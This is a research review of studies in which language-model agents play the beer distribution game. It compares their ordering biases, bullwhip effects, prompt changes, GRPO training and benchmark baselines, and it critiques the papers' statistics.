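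Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B also appear in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where sharing information didn't help either model and made Llama's orders more variable. Results for DeepSeek-V3 also differ between studies. Sharing clearly helped it in the study of reasoning models but had no significant overall effect in the rerun of Croson and Donohue's experiment. The choice of model can't explain these differences, but the studies also used different prompts, shared figures, game lengths and costs for each agent to minimise. A finding that "language models benefit from shared information" therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

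### Negotiation and better prompts

In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (2024; journal version 2026), Jannelli, Schoepf and colleagues let neighbouring agents negotiate their orders. The downstream agent opens by stating how much it wants and arguing for that amount from what it has observed. It then tends to hold its position, while the upstream agent usually gives way. Jannelli and colleagues call these attitudes "stubborn" and "suggestible".

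Negotiation can reduce the bullwhip effect, probably because a supplier that knows why an order is large is less likely to mistake it for a lasting rise in demand. But a supplier that nearly always gives in won't correct a customer that asks for too much. The downstream agent might be firm because it speaks first rather than because of its place in the chain, and letting the upstream agent speak first would test this. Jannelli and colleagues note that the prompt, and which agent delivers it, strongly affect behaviour.

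Negotiation also breaks the beer game's ban on talking, so these teams have an easier task than Sterman's players. Agents that can talk may also make agreements that hurt customers. *MANGO Arena* (2026) sets rules that distinguish useful information sharing from these agreements in a disrupted supply chain.

A better prompt may help even without communication between stages. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) use structured guidance from people to find prompts that make GPT-4o reason more reliably. Compared with unguided GPT-4o, the method made orders less variable and lowered total costs, with the largest gains at the distributor and the factory. They found it more useful than giving the model reference material to look up or asking it to reason step by step.

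In Croson and colleagues' experiments, explaining the best rule to people steadied their orders, but they still neglected the supply line. It would be useful to know whether the guided prompts changed the weight GPT-4o gave its supply line or only made its orders more cautious.

### Four recent models and a typhoon warning

Joo and colleagues tested the newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In their test, all goods from the factory reach the importer through a port that a typhoon may close for three days, which would cut off about 12 units. On day 11, all four companies receive a warning of a 50 per cent chance of closure. On day 15 an update raises the chance to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30, and on day 17 the port closes or stays open. An order takes four days to arrive, so after the warning the importer has only days 11 and 12 to order goods that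 will get through before a closure.

The right response to a warning is small. Under the best simple rule, only the importer responds, by ordering half of the expected shortage, which is 3 units at the first warning. Over 1,000 simulated demand sequences, this rule cut the chain's cost by about 1 per cent on average.

The language models ran on ten of those sequences. The table compares them with two teams, one that keeps fixed stock targets and one that follows the Sterman formula. In both teams, the importer's target rises by the full expected shortage. The extra orders are for cases where the update raises the risk.

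| Who runs the four companies | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered on days 11 to 15 | Change in expected cost from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | 593 | 14.0 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169 |
| Sterman formula | 1,284 | 8.6 | −6 |

In normal weather, orders varied less than customer demand at every stage for all four models, so none of them showed the classic bullwhip effect. But steady orders didn't guarantee low costs. A team that just passed on the orders it received would pay about 960 over these 40 days. Terra and Sol paid much less than that, Opus paid slightly less, and Sonnet paid more. The two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, had higher costs than the other two mainly because they held more stock.

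The warning raised the costs of the Opus and Sonnet chains on all ten demand sequences. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Retailers and wholesalers don't buy through the port, so when they stock up before a closure, they take beer that the importer is about to need. Individual decisions often looked harmless. On day 11, for example, Sonnet's retailer explained that the possible closure justified "a small buffer". In Sonnet's chain, when the update raised the risk and the port closed, the importer's total backlog over the run was three times as large with the warning as without it.

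Sol, Opus and Sonnet overreacted to the warning, while Terra ordered about as much extra as the fixed-target team. No people have played under the same warnings, so it is too early to call the overreaction a human mistake. The results also come from one prompt, with the models set to a low level of reasoning. Ten demand sequences are enough to detect Sonnet's loss but not a small gain or loss, especially since Long and colleagues found that a language model's orders can vary in the same situation.

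### Do the models forget beer on order?

People and language models may both order badly because they neglect the supply line, the beer they have ordered but not yet received. Jiang and colleagues estimated how their agents' orders responded to stock and to beer on order. All their teams, including those with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, gave less weight to beer on order than to stock. The researchers conclude that the models share this human bias and that it is the main reason a single stronger agent can make a team worse.

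That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Their test shows the direction of the difference but not its size, so an agent that counts 90 per cent of its supply line gets the same result as one that counts 10 per cent. They also found that agents trained with IPPO and MAPPO, which learned from costs and never from human text, underweighted the supply line. A model can therefore get this result without having picked up a human habit. The study also assumes that players know the demand distribution, but none of the prompts printed in the paper states it, so reasonable forecasting could account for some of the amplification.

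Joo and colleagues measure how much weight an agent gives to beer on order relative to stock, allowing for its tendency to repeat its previous order. Sterman's human players counted 34 per cent of their supply line on average.

| Model | Share of the supply line counted | Share of a stock gap corrected each day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69 to 90% | 13 to 28% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47 to 80% | 14 to 25% |
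| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 to 84% | 18 to 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 6 to 8% |

Terra, Sol and Opus still undercount beer already on order, but much less than people did. Sonnet counts less of it than people did, and its retailer and factory ordered more when more was already on the way. Yet Sonnet's orders were steadier than customer demand in normal weather, which its slow corrections can explain. If a player is 12 cases short and orders 7 per cent of the gap each period, each extra order is less than one case. By the time the first extra beer arrives four periods later, the player has ordered only about 3 extra cases, so ignoring them does little harm. A player who corrects half the gap each period would have ordered 24 extra cases by then.

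In normal weather, Sonnet therefore makes the same mistake as human players but doesn't get the same result. During the typhoon, it counted less of its supply line than any other model and lost the most. Joo and colleagues found that fixed-target teams that stocked up by the same amount lost far less, so the size of Sonnet's initial reaction doesn't explain its loss. Neglect of the supply line might explain it, but a comparison of four models can't establish that.

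The reasons a model writes for its orders can't settle whether it repeats human mistakes, because they may be as unreliable as those of Sterman's players, who blamed their customers. Zhang and colleagues scored the reasoning that Llama 3.3 70B wrote before each decision. In the beer game, the more the model justified repeating the same order, the further its average order was from the human average. They conclude that people tend to err by adjusting too much and too erratically, while the model often errs by repeating a poor order.

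Simpler tasks could help separate the causes. *AIM-Bench* (2025) tests language models on inventory problems ranging from a single stocking decision to a whole supply network. A bias that appears in a single decision can't come from forgetting earlier orders, because there are none. For the beer game, Joo and colleagues suggest adding each agent's inventory position to its prompt. If Sonnet then ordered well, its problem would be in combining the figures that make up that position, and a one-line change to the prompt would fix it.

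## Can training make language-model agents reliable?

Reinforcement learning made one small language model play the beer game more consistently, and cut its mean cost by 40 per cent and the cost of its worst game by about half. A simple limit on spending made the untrained model about as consistent, but its costs were higher than the trained model's. Both results come from Long and colleagues, who had the same models play the same game many times and measured how much the results varied.

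### Thirty runs of one game

In each game, four copies of one language model each manage one of the four stages, without sharing information. The main tests last 25 weeks, with 30 runs per setting. The rules, prompts and customer demand don't change between runs, so any difference in cost comes from the models' replies.

Each week's prompt gives the stage its costs and delays, its stock and backlog, the latest incoming order, the last order it placed and the last delivery it received. The amount of beer on order appears only in an optional line. Without that line, a model may neglect its supply line because the prompt doesn't show its size. The reply must contain only the order, so a model that doesn't reason privately beforehand has to give a number without doing any arithmetic first.

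| Untrained model | Mean cost over 25 weeks | Cost of worst run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |

For GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the worst of 30 runs cost 2.2 times the mean. A company runs its supply chain only once, so a low mean wouldn't help if it got the worst run.

General capability is a poor guide to beer-game costs, at least among GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-3 4B. Long and colleagues conclude that a model's capability matters more than anything else they varied, and upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent in a 20-week version of the game. But Qwen-3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, had costs 60 per cent lower than GPT-5 mini's over 25 weeks.

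Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 couldn't play properly, breaking basic rules for placing an order in more than a quarter of cases.

### Spending limits, shared demand and new wording

Long and colleagues tried several ways to improve the models without training them. They gave each agent a fixed budget for buying beer over the whole game, which stops it from placing enormous orders when it runs short of beer. They also used a central program to share each week's customer purchases with every stage. They reworded the goal from minimising total costs to minimising "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs". The table gives mean costs in the 20-week game.

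| Model | No changes | Budget cap | Shared demand | Reworded goal | Cap and shared demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 2,620 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,758 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 708 | 678 | 1,236 | 652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | 3,956 | – |

The cap lowered costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 per cent for Qwen. A model that rarely over-orders has little to gain from a cap. In the 25-week tests, Long and colleagues set the cap at twice total customer demand, which neither the players nor anyone in a real supply chain knows in advance. A cap based on a poor forecast could stop a stage from responding to a real rise in sales.

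Sharing current demand helped all four models. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's cost further, to 2,171, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Sharing inventory positions or the amount of beer on order helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. That is a reason to doubt Joo and colleagues' suggestion that adding the inventory position to a prompt might fix a model's ordering.

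With the new wording, costs rose by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 70 per cent for Qwen, and fell by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures don't support Long and colleagues' claim that the effect is negligible for advanced models. GPT-5 mini's increase could be due to chance, given how much its costs vary between runs, but Qwen's is much harder to explain that way.

Two entries in the results table may be mislabelled or miscopied. The Qwen model is listed as Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct in the table but described as Qwen-3 4B in the text. The table also gives GPT-4.1 mini the same untrained cost as GPT-4o mini, 7,093, which casts doubt on the 33 per cent saving reported for GPT-4.1 mini with the reworded goal.

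Anyone can try some of these changes in *The GenAI Beer Distribution Game Simulator*, the public version of the game, which lets visitors adjust the settings and share demand data. It runs on GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker models.

### How good were the students?

Long and colleagues compare the models with more than 100 Georgia Tech students. The students played in teams, so the comparison rests on only 12 games, from one class in April 2024 and another in April 2025. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) describe the players as undergraduates in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a shorter account for managers. The longer paper's references to "human experts" and "trained professionals" therefore don't fit the players.

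The paper lists every team's cost, so it is possible to check the averages.

| Student teams | 20 weeks | 25 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Teams counted | 11 | 6 |
| Mean cost as reported | 3,207 | 6,739 |
| Mean of the listed costs | 3,207 | 6,239 |
| Median | 1,735 | 3,528 |
| Best team | 696 | 1,583 |
| Worst team counted | 8,785 | 14,755 |
| Team left out as an anomaly | 208,920 | 79,879 |

The reported 25-week mean is 500 dollars higher than the mean of the six costs it is based on, probably because of an arithmetic or typing error.

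Long and colleagues report savings of 33 per cent for untrained GPT-5 mini and 77 per cent for untrained Qwen. Both percentages come from the 20-week game, where the student average was 3,207, as do the headline savings of 67 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 80 per cent for Qwen. Combining the untrained models' percentages with their 25-week costs, 3,927 for GPT-5 mini and 1,585 for Qwen, therefore gives two different student averages, about 5,860 and 6,890. Against the corrected 25-week mean, untrained GPT-5 mini saves 37 per cent and untrained Qwen 75 per cent.

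A few teams with very high costs raise the student mean. In the 20-week game, four of the 11 teams account for 76 per cent of the students' total cost, while seven teams had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average of 2,142. GPT-5 mini therefore beat the students on average mainly by avoiding their worst failures.

Leaving out the two extreme results favours the students. With the 208,920-dollar team included, the 20-week average would be about 20,350 dollars. But a single team can multiply the average by six, so the median is a safer benchmark.

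The agents may also have had an easier game than the students. Long and colleagues describe the students' delays as two weeks at each step, but in the example prompt they print, orders reach the supplier after one week. If the agents' orders did arrive a week sooner, the shorter delay could account for some of their advantage.

### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues use the term agent bullwhip for the growth of differences between runs as orders move up the chain or as the weeks pass. Let $O_i^{(r)}(t)$ be the order that stage $i$ places in week $t$ of run $r$. The run-to-run variance of that order is

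$$\sigma_i^2(t) = \mathrm{Var}_r\bigl(O_i^{(r)}(t)\bigr).$$

Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance is larger at one stage than at the stage below it in the same week, or when it grows from one week to the next at the same stage:

$$\sigma_i^2(t) > \sigma_{i-1}^2(t) \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma_i^2(t+1) > \sigma_i^2(t).$$

The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares orders across weeks within one game, while agent bullwhip compares orders in the same week across many games. A factory that orders 40 cases in week 20 of every game, and far fewer in other weeks, can have a severe ordinary bullwhip effect and no agent bullwhip. If a factory orders 6 cases every week in half the games and 10 every week in the other half, its orders never change within a game, but their variance across games is 4.

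Untrained Qwen-3 4B showed agent bullwhip both along the supply chain and over time. In week 15, the retailer's orders were almost the same in all 30 runs. Orders varied more at the wholesaler and most at the distributor and the factory. The distributor's orders also varied more between runs as the game went on, because different early orders left it with different stock, backlog and deliveries to respond to later.

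### Separating demand from decisions

When customer demand also changes between runs, some of the variation in orders is a response to demand. The law of total variance separates this part from the variation that the agents themselves create. If $D$ is the whole path of customer demand, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(O_i(t)\bigr) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}[O_i(t) \mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{demand-driven}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(O_i(t) \mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{decision-driven}}.$$

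Suppose that when sales are low, the factory orders either 4 or 8 cases in week 15, with equal probability. When sales are high, it orders either 10 or 14, again with equal probability. Low and high sales are equally likely. The average order is 6 cases with low sales and 12 with high sales, which gives a demand-driven variance of 9. Each order is 2 cases above or below its average, which gives a decision-driven variance of 4 and a total variance of 13.

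If customers buy 8 cases a week in every run, demand can't cause any difference between runs, so all the variance between them comes from the agents' decisions. The same holds if demand changes from week to week, as long as it follows the same path in every run.

Long and colleagues call the upstream growth of the decision-driven part decision bullwhip. To explain it, they model each stage as a base-stock player that can't quite settle on its target. Each week the target is a multiple of the demand forecast plus a random error $\varepsilon_i(t)$. If the forecast never changes, the stage orders what its customer ordered plus

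$$\varepsilon_i(t) - \varepsilon_i(t-1).$$

If a stage sets its target 3 cases too high this week, it orders 3 extra cases. If its target is right next week, it then orders 3 fewer than it otherwise would. One random error therefore disturbs two orders, and the stage's supplier has to respond to both while making errors of its own.

The table gives the order variance when demand is fixed and each stage's target has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 case. The last column gives lower bounds from Long and colleagues' theorem, assuming that every stage forecasts by exponential smoothing with the settings that multiplied order variance by 3.04 in the earlier calculation.

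| Orders placed by | Forecast never changes | Forecast by exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2 | at least 2 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | at least 8 |
| Distributor | 6 | at least 27 |
| Factory | 8 | at least 83 |

The errors add up even without forecasting, but a stage that forecasts also mistakes some of its customer's errors for changes in demand and amplifies them. With forecasting, an error of about one case in each target gives the factory's orders a standard deviation of at least 9 cases. Sharing customer demand can stop stages from misreading each other's errors, but they will still make errors.

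The model explains the growth in variance up the chain better than its growth over time. Long and colleagues prove that run-to-run variance never falls from one week to the next in this model, but it levels off. A retailer that doesn't forecast reaches its full variance in the second week. Upstream stages take longer because errors take time to reach them. Any growth after variance levels off would need another cause, such as shortages, which the simplified model leaves out because it allows negative orders.

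An unsteady target may also reconcile the two accounts of the research. The longer paper attributes the instability to the lack of a stable ordering policy. The article for managers reports that newer reasoning models often raised their inventory position to a target, which is the base-stock policy. A model could do this every week and still be unreliable if it chose a different target each time.

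### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order in the game, first with 10 replies and then with 100. Orders still differed widely between runs, and extreme orders remained.

They conclude that the instability comes from a poor policy and not from random noise in the replies. But the policy can't be the whole explanation. With fixed demand, a model that always gave the same reply to the same prompt would produce identical runs, however bad its orders were. Randomness in the replies must therefore start the differences between runs, and the policy determines how much they grow.

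Their theoretical model doesn't explain the failure either. In it, the decision-driven variance at every stage is proportional to the variance of the random errors, so a vote that halved the error variance would also halve the factory's order variance. Voting must therefore have done little to steady the individual orders.

One possible reason is that the votes were close. Suppose a model orders 8 cases in 30 per cent of its replies and 12 cases in 28 per cent. In a vote over 100 replies, 12 cases would still get more votes than 8 nearly 40 per cent of the time. If the shares were 40 and 20 per cent, the less common order would almost never win. Once a close vote has different winners in two runs, the stage has a different amount of stock in each, later prompts contain different numbers, and the runs grow further apart. Researchers could test this explanation by publishing how the 100 replies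 split each week.

Even if voting had worked, it would have made the model consistent without making it good. GPT-4o mini was consistent but performed poorly. In the 20-week game, the standard deviation of its costs was only 13 per cent of the mean, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-5 mini, but its mean cost was more than twice the students'.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Long and colleagues changed the policy itself by training Qwen-3 4B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each game relative to others played by the same model.

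1. The current model plays a group of $G$ separate games, running all four stages in each.
2. A program scores the model's orders by the costs that followed. Lower costs mean a higher reward.
3. It compares each reward $R_g$ with the rest of the group to get a normalised advantage:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{sd}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

4. As in PPO, it makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, then discards the games and starts again.

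If four games cost 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 dollars, the mean is 1,100 and the standard deviation is about 224. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Games costing 800, 801, 802 and 803 dollars would get the same four advantages, so the program can change the model just as much in response to differences that are probably due to luck.

GRPO differs from PPO mainly in having no critic. This saves computation, since a critic for a language model is usually another large network. That is a more convincing reason to omit the critic than Long and colleagues' argument that it would be unreliable in the beer game, because each agent sees so little and costs arrive so late. Mousa and colleagues used PPO with critics to train small networks on a supply chain with similar problems, and the networks learned good policies.

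Without a critic, training can penalize an order for problems that began earlier. Suppose the retailer already has 40 unsold cases by week 15 of one game. Its costs will be high from then on whatever it orders, so even a sensible order that week looks bad when compared with other games. A critic would have predicted the high costs, but GRPO needs enough games for such unfair comparisons to average out. Long and colleagues report neither the group size nor the number of training steps, so it is hard to judge how much training the model needed.

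They describe four reward designs, which differ in how they score an order. The reported results use an agent's own cost-to-go, which is everything its stage pays from the current week to the end of the game:

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T} \bigl(h\,H_i(s) + b\,B_i(s)\bigr).$$

An order in week 10 can't change the costs of week 9, so leaving out the costs of earlier weeks removes noise from the comparison. Leaving out the other three stages' costs also removes noise, but then training doesn't directly reward an agent for lowering its teammates' costs.

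All four stages train one shared set of weights, and the prompt specifies which stage the model is running. A 25-week game therefore supplies 100 orders for training. The training games use varied demand, so the model can't succeed by memorising a single pattern. After training, each stage runs its own copy of the model using only local information, which makes this another case of centralised training with decentralised execution.

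*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) lists two variants of GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, that address biases related to the length of a model's replies. The variants' developers worked on reasoning tasks with a single reply, whereas a beer-game agent places a long series of orders. Length bias should matter little if the agent replies with only a number.

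### What training changed

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Cost of worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Trained with one shared model | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a team's cost across runs, divided by the mean. Training halved it and lowered the mean, so the standard deviation fell by about 70 per cent, from roughly 412 dollars to 124. The trained model's worst run cost less than the best student team's 1,583 dollars. The mean fell by 633 dollars, about eight times the standard error of that difference, so chance differences between runs can't explain the fall.

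The reward does not penalize inconsistency. Training probably improved consistency because it makes costly orders less likely, and the rare, very large orders that ruin a game are among the costliest.

The budget cap made the untrained model almost as consistent as training did. It lowered that model's mean cost by 22 per cent and its worst cost by 45 per cent, while adding it to the trained model brought only small further gains. Training's clearest advantage is therefore a lower average cost. A company can't train models this way if their weights are not public, as with GPT-5 mini, but it can still use a cap.

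Thirty runs can't rule out rare but serious failures. If the trained team failed badly in 1 per cent of games, 30 runs would still have a 74 per cent chance of including no such failure. Even after 30 good results, a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent would be plausible by the usual 95 per cent standard. The runs also can't show how much the result would change if Long and colleagues retrained the model from scratch.

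Another approach is to keep the language model out of the weekly decisions. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that writes inventory policies as code. An ordinary program places the same order whenever it is given the same inputs, so the model's randomness can affect which policy it writes but not the policy's weekly orders. A company can also read and test the code before using it.

### One shared model or four separate ones?

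Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each stage, using only that stage's costs. These agents did worse than the untrained model. Their orders still varied widely between runs, with extreme orders in the later weeks. The budget cap made them more reliable but did not make up for the poor training.

Long and colleagues take this as evidence that agents must learn from costs across the whole chain. But they describe the successful method as training on system-level rewards, so the comparison changes both the reward and whether the agents share a model. Either change could have caused the difference.

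The two methods' rewards may not have differed much, because the reported results for the shared model also use each agent's own cost-to-go. If so, sharing one model probably explains most of the gap, and the labels "global" and "local" describe them poorly.

Sharing one model across the four stages could help for three reasons. A shared model learns from 100 orders a game, while each separate model learns from 25. The stages also face nearly the same problem, so what the model learns about delays at the wholesaler is useful at the distributor. Finally, four separate models have to keep adapting to one another's changes.

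Earlier evidence suggests that the reward matters more than sharing a network. When Mousa and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own stage's profit, results fell sharply, while sharing a network brought no improvement over using separate ones. But their agents were small networks trained from scratch, and a language model that can already interpret the written rules may benefit more from sharing.

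Two more experiments, together with the existing results, would show how much each change contributes. One would train four separate models on the team's cost, and the other would train a shared model on it.

### A missing comparison

Long and colleagues show that training improved the model, but they report no cost for a base-stock team, so their results don't show how close the model came to good play. They call their game the classical one. If it used classic demand on the standard board, a team that passed every order on unchanged would pay 528 dollars over 25 weeks, and a team that switched to fixed targets in week 5 would pay at most 204. The trained model's cost of 952 would then be well above both. With random demand or different starting stocks, the benchmarks could be much higher. Running both rules in the study's simulator would give benchmarks for the game it used and take very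 little computing.

*MANGO Arena* does include such a comparison, in a supply chain where a fire disrupts a supplier. It tests three language models under two conditions each, and in five of the six cases the chain scored lower than it did with simple scripted rules. Customers still received at least 94 per cent of what they ordered in every game, so the problem was not poor service. The variance of the language-model retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for the base-stock retailer. (A fixed target would not have amplified demand at all, so that retailer's target presumably changed with its forecasts.)

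The language models often ordered in bursts. A typical series of orders from one retailer was 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. Nothing in the game made batch ordering cheaper, and the agents' stated reasons suggest that they were tracking both their stock and incoming goods.

These agents were untrained, and a model trained with GRPO might do better. The models that Long and colleagues tested without training also date from 2025 or earlier. The newer models that Joo and colleagues tested ordered steadily without training, but two of them still had clearly higher costs than fixed targets did, so a newer model may still benefit a good deal from training.

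## What does a good beer-game score show?

A low cost shows that an agent played one version of the beer game well. To judge how well, readers need to know what a simple rule would have cost in the same version, and many papers don't report that. Readers can't use costs from other papers instead, because researchers change almost every setting that affects cost.

### One policy, two very different costs

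| | Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues, normal demand | Long and colleagues | *EnterpriseBench* | *MANGO Arena* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | 10 a week on average | 4 a week, then 8 | 100 a week, then 400 | 12 a period, give or take 3 |
| Information + shipping delay | 2 + 2 weeks | 1 + 2 weeks in the printed prompt | 1 + 2 weeks | 1 + 2 periods |
| Weekly cost of owing a unit | 10 at the retailer, nothing upstream | 1 | 1 | None, because unfilled orders lapse |
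| Length | 100 weeks | 20 or 25 weeks | 25 weeks | 12 periods |
| Seen before ordering | Incoming order, but not the delivery | Both | Both | Both, plus public messages |
| Stages the tested agents run | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A one-week difference in delay can change what a score means. On the standard board, a team that passes every order on unchanged pays 528 dollars over 25 weeks. The same policy costs 156 dollars if the information delay is one week instead of two, as in the prompt that Long and colleagues print, and the factory's lead time stays at three weeks. With those delays, the rise in demand from 4 to 8 drains 3 × 4 = 12 cases from each stage, which is exactly the stock it starts with, so no stage runs short.

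### A test from the retailer's seat

The beer game in *EnterpriseBench* is harder for the retailer than the standard one. Demand quadruples in week 2, when the retailer has 400 units in stock. If deliveries follow the usual sequence, nothing ordered after the rise can arrive before week 5. Even a perfect retailer would then have a backlog of 200 units in week 3 and 500 in week 4, unless it had guessed that the rise was coming.

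The retailer also depends on erratic suppliers. Each week, each of the three co-players orders what its customer ordered, plus any backlog and the whole gap between its stock and its target. They ignore beer already on order, so a wholesaler that is 100 units short orders 300 extra units before the first of them arrives. A retailer can do little about this. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues found that their learning retailer cut the costs of a team of error-prone players by only 4 per cent.

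*EnterpriseBench* compares nine ways of organising a language model's work, such as having it criticise its own answer or having several copies discuss each order. Discussion had the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 (19,400) and the highest with GPT-4.1 (54,700). The paper concludes that a method has to suit the model it runs on. But it lists only one cost for each combination of method and model and doesn't show how much costs varied between runs, so chance could also explain the reversal.

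With a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, five of the seven methods had the same cost of 46,700. Demand and the co-players' rules are fixed, so identical orders always produce identical costs. The five methods probably all followed the same simple rule, perhaps ordering the amount demanded each week. The paper gives no cost for any simple rule, so it is hard to say whether 46,700 is a bad score or 19,400 a good one.

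### Good compared with what?

The language model that Long and colleagues trained had a mean cost of $952 over 25 weeks of classic demand, which could be an excellent result or a poor one.

| Baseline | Its cost | The trained model's cost in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of six student teams | 6,239 | 85% lower |
| Median student team | 3,528 | 73% lower |
| The same model, untrained | 1,585 | 40% lower |
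| Passing orders on, standard board | 528 | 80% higher |
| Fixed targets from week 5, standard board | 204 at most | More than four times as high |

Student teams show how people play, but their median score is a safer baseline than their mean. Simulated players are more consistent, but their designers choose how badly they play, and the worse they play, the more room a learned policy has to improve on them.

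The optimum would be the best baseline, but it has been derived only for some versions of the game. Some researchers instead use a planner with perfect foresight, which no real player could match. The most practical baseline is a simple rule in which each player orders the same amount that was just ordered from it. This rule needs no tuning and takes seconds to simulate, so an agent that can't beat it has probably learned little about managing stock.

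For researchers who want agents to stand in for people, a good score is a humanlike one. Jiang and colleagues tested a rule that sets its stock target from recent demand and found no significant bullwhip effect (p = 0.37). They count this against the rule because it fails to reproduce human inefficiency, though a company choosing an ordering system would see it as an advantage.

### Steady orders can be expensive

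If all four players order 4 cases every week regardless of demand, their orders have no variance, so by the usual measure they have eliminated the bullwhip effect. But under classic demand the retailer falls another 4 cases behind every week and owes 116 by week 36. The team pays $2,418, more than the $2,028 average for Sterman's teams, whose orders swung wildly.

A less extreme case comes from *MANGO Arena*, where four language-model agents each run a company. In games without a disruption, orders at the two companies furthest upstream varied less with GPT-6 Luna than with a scripted base-stock rule. GPT-6 Luna's chain still had the lower financial score and filled 96 per cent of customer demand instead of all of it.

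The choice between mean and median can reverse a finding. Among the Wisconsin-Madison students who repeated Croson and Donohue's experiment, seeing everyone's stock cut the median variance of orders by more than a third. But the mean variance rose from 1,148 to 4,647, according to the figures Jiang and colleagues compile. The mean mostly reflects a few players who placed enormous orders. A company might employ one of those players, so it would need to know both the mean and the median.

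The cost of the worst game matters too, but it depends on how many games the researchers ran. If costs follow a normal distribution, the worst of 10 games is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst of 100 about 2.5. An agent can therefore look less reliable just because researchers tested it in more games.

### Could a model already know the answer?

Teachers have used the same step in demand, from 4 cases to 8, for decades, so a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of it. The example prompt from Long and colleagues even begins by telling the model that it is "the Retailer in the Beer Distribution Game".

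A team that remembered the step could set the right fixed targets, which cost only about a quarter as much as passing orders on. A factory that remembered it could also ignore a distributor's panicked orders.

The untrained models made little use of any such knowledge. GPT-5 mini's teams had, on average, more than seven times the cost of passing orders on. The trained model is harder to judge. Average demand varied between its training games, from 5 to 20 cases a week in one set and from 8 to 20 in the other, but never changed partway through a game. Training therefore can't have taught the model about the step in demand, though it could have taught the model to use what it already remembered.

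Several tests would help to separate memory from skill:

- Remove the game's name from the prompt, and call the product something other than beer.
- Move the step to week 9, make it 4 to 6, or have demand fall instead.
- Multiply every quantity by seven and divide the unit costs by seven. The problem is essentially the same, but the familiar numbers are gone.
- Keep demand at 4 throughout. A retailer that expects the step may start ordering more around week 5 anyway.

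Long and colleagues have already run the last of these for another purpose. They report that the retailer's orders varied only modestly between runs and that orders upstream varied more, but they don't discuss the average order, which is where memory would show. *EnterpriseBench* also hides the familiar numbers through its scale, but it changes too much else for a clean comparison.

### Identical cards, different chains

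*MANGO Arena* adapts a classroom factory game to a chain of four companies: a retailer, a distributor, a factory and the factory's supplier. Half the games include a fire that stops the supplier's production for three periods. A number called a seed fixes the customer demand, so researchers can replay a game with the same demand cards.

The table shows two runs of GPT-6 Luna in the games with a fire. Each figure is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

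| Seed | Factory, first run | Factory, second run | Supplier, first run | Supplier, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The prompts and settings were identical too, so the differences come from randomness in the model's replies, which the chain amplified. These differences are large enough to change the conclusions. In the second run, the fire seemed to increase the factory's ratio about sixfold, from 17.1 without a fire to 99.4 with one. In the first run, the ratio was 63.6 without a fire and 59.5 with one, although technical failures affected some of the games without a fire.

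In the first round of tests, 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 replies reached the length limit before giving an order. The simulator counted each as an order of zero and a rule violation. Tripling the limit left seven failures, in which the model used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning. Without a separate count of failed replies, readers would have mistaken a software fault for bad judgement.

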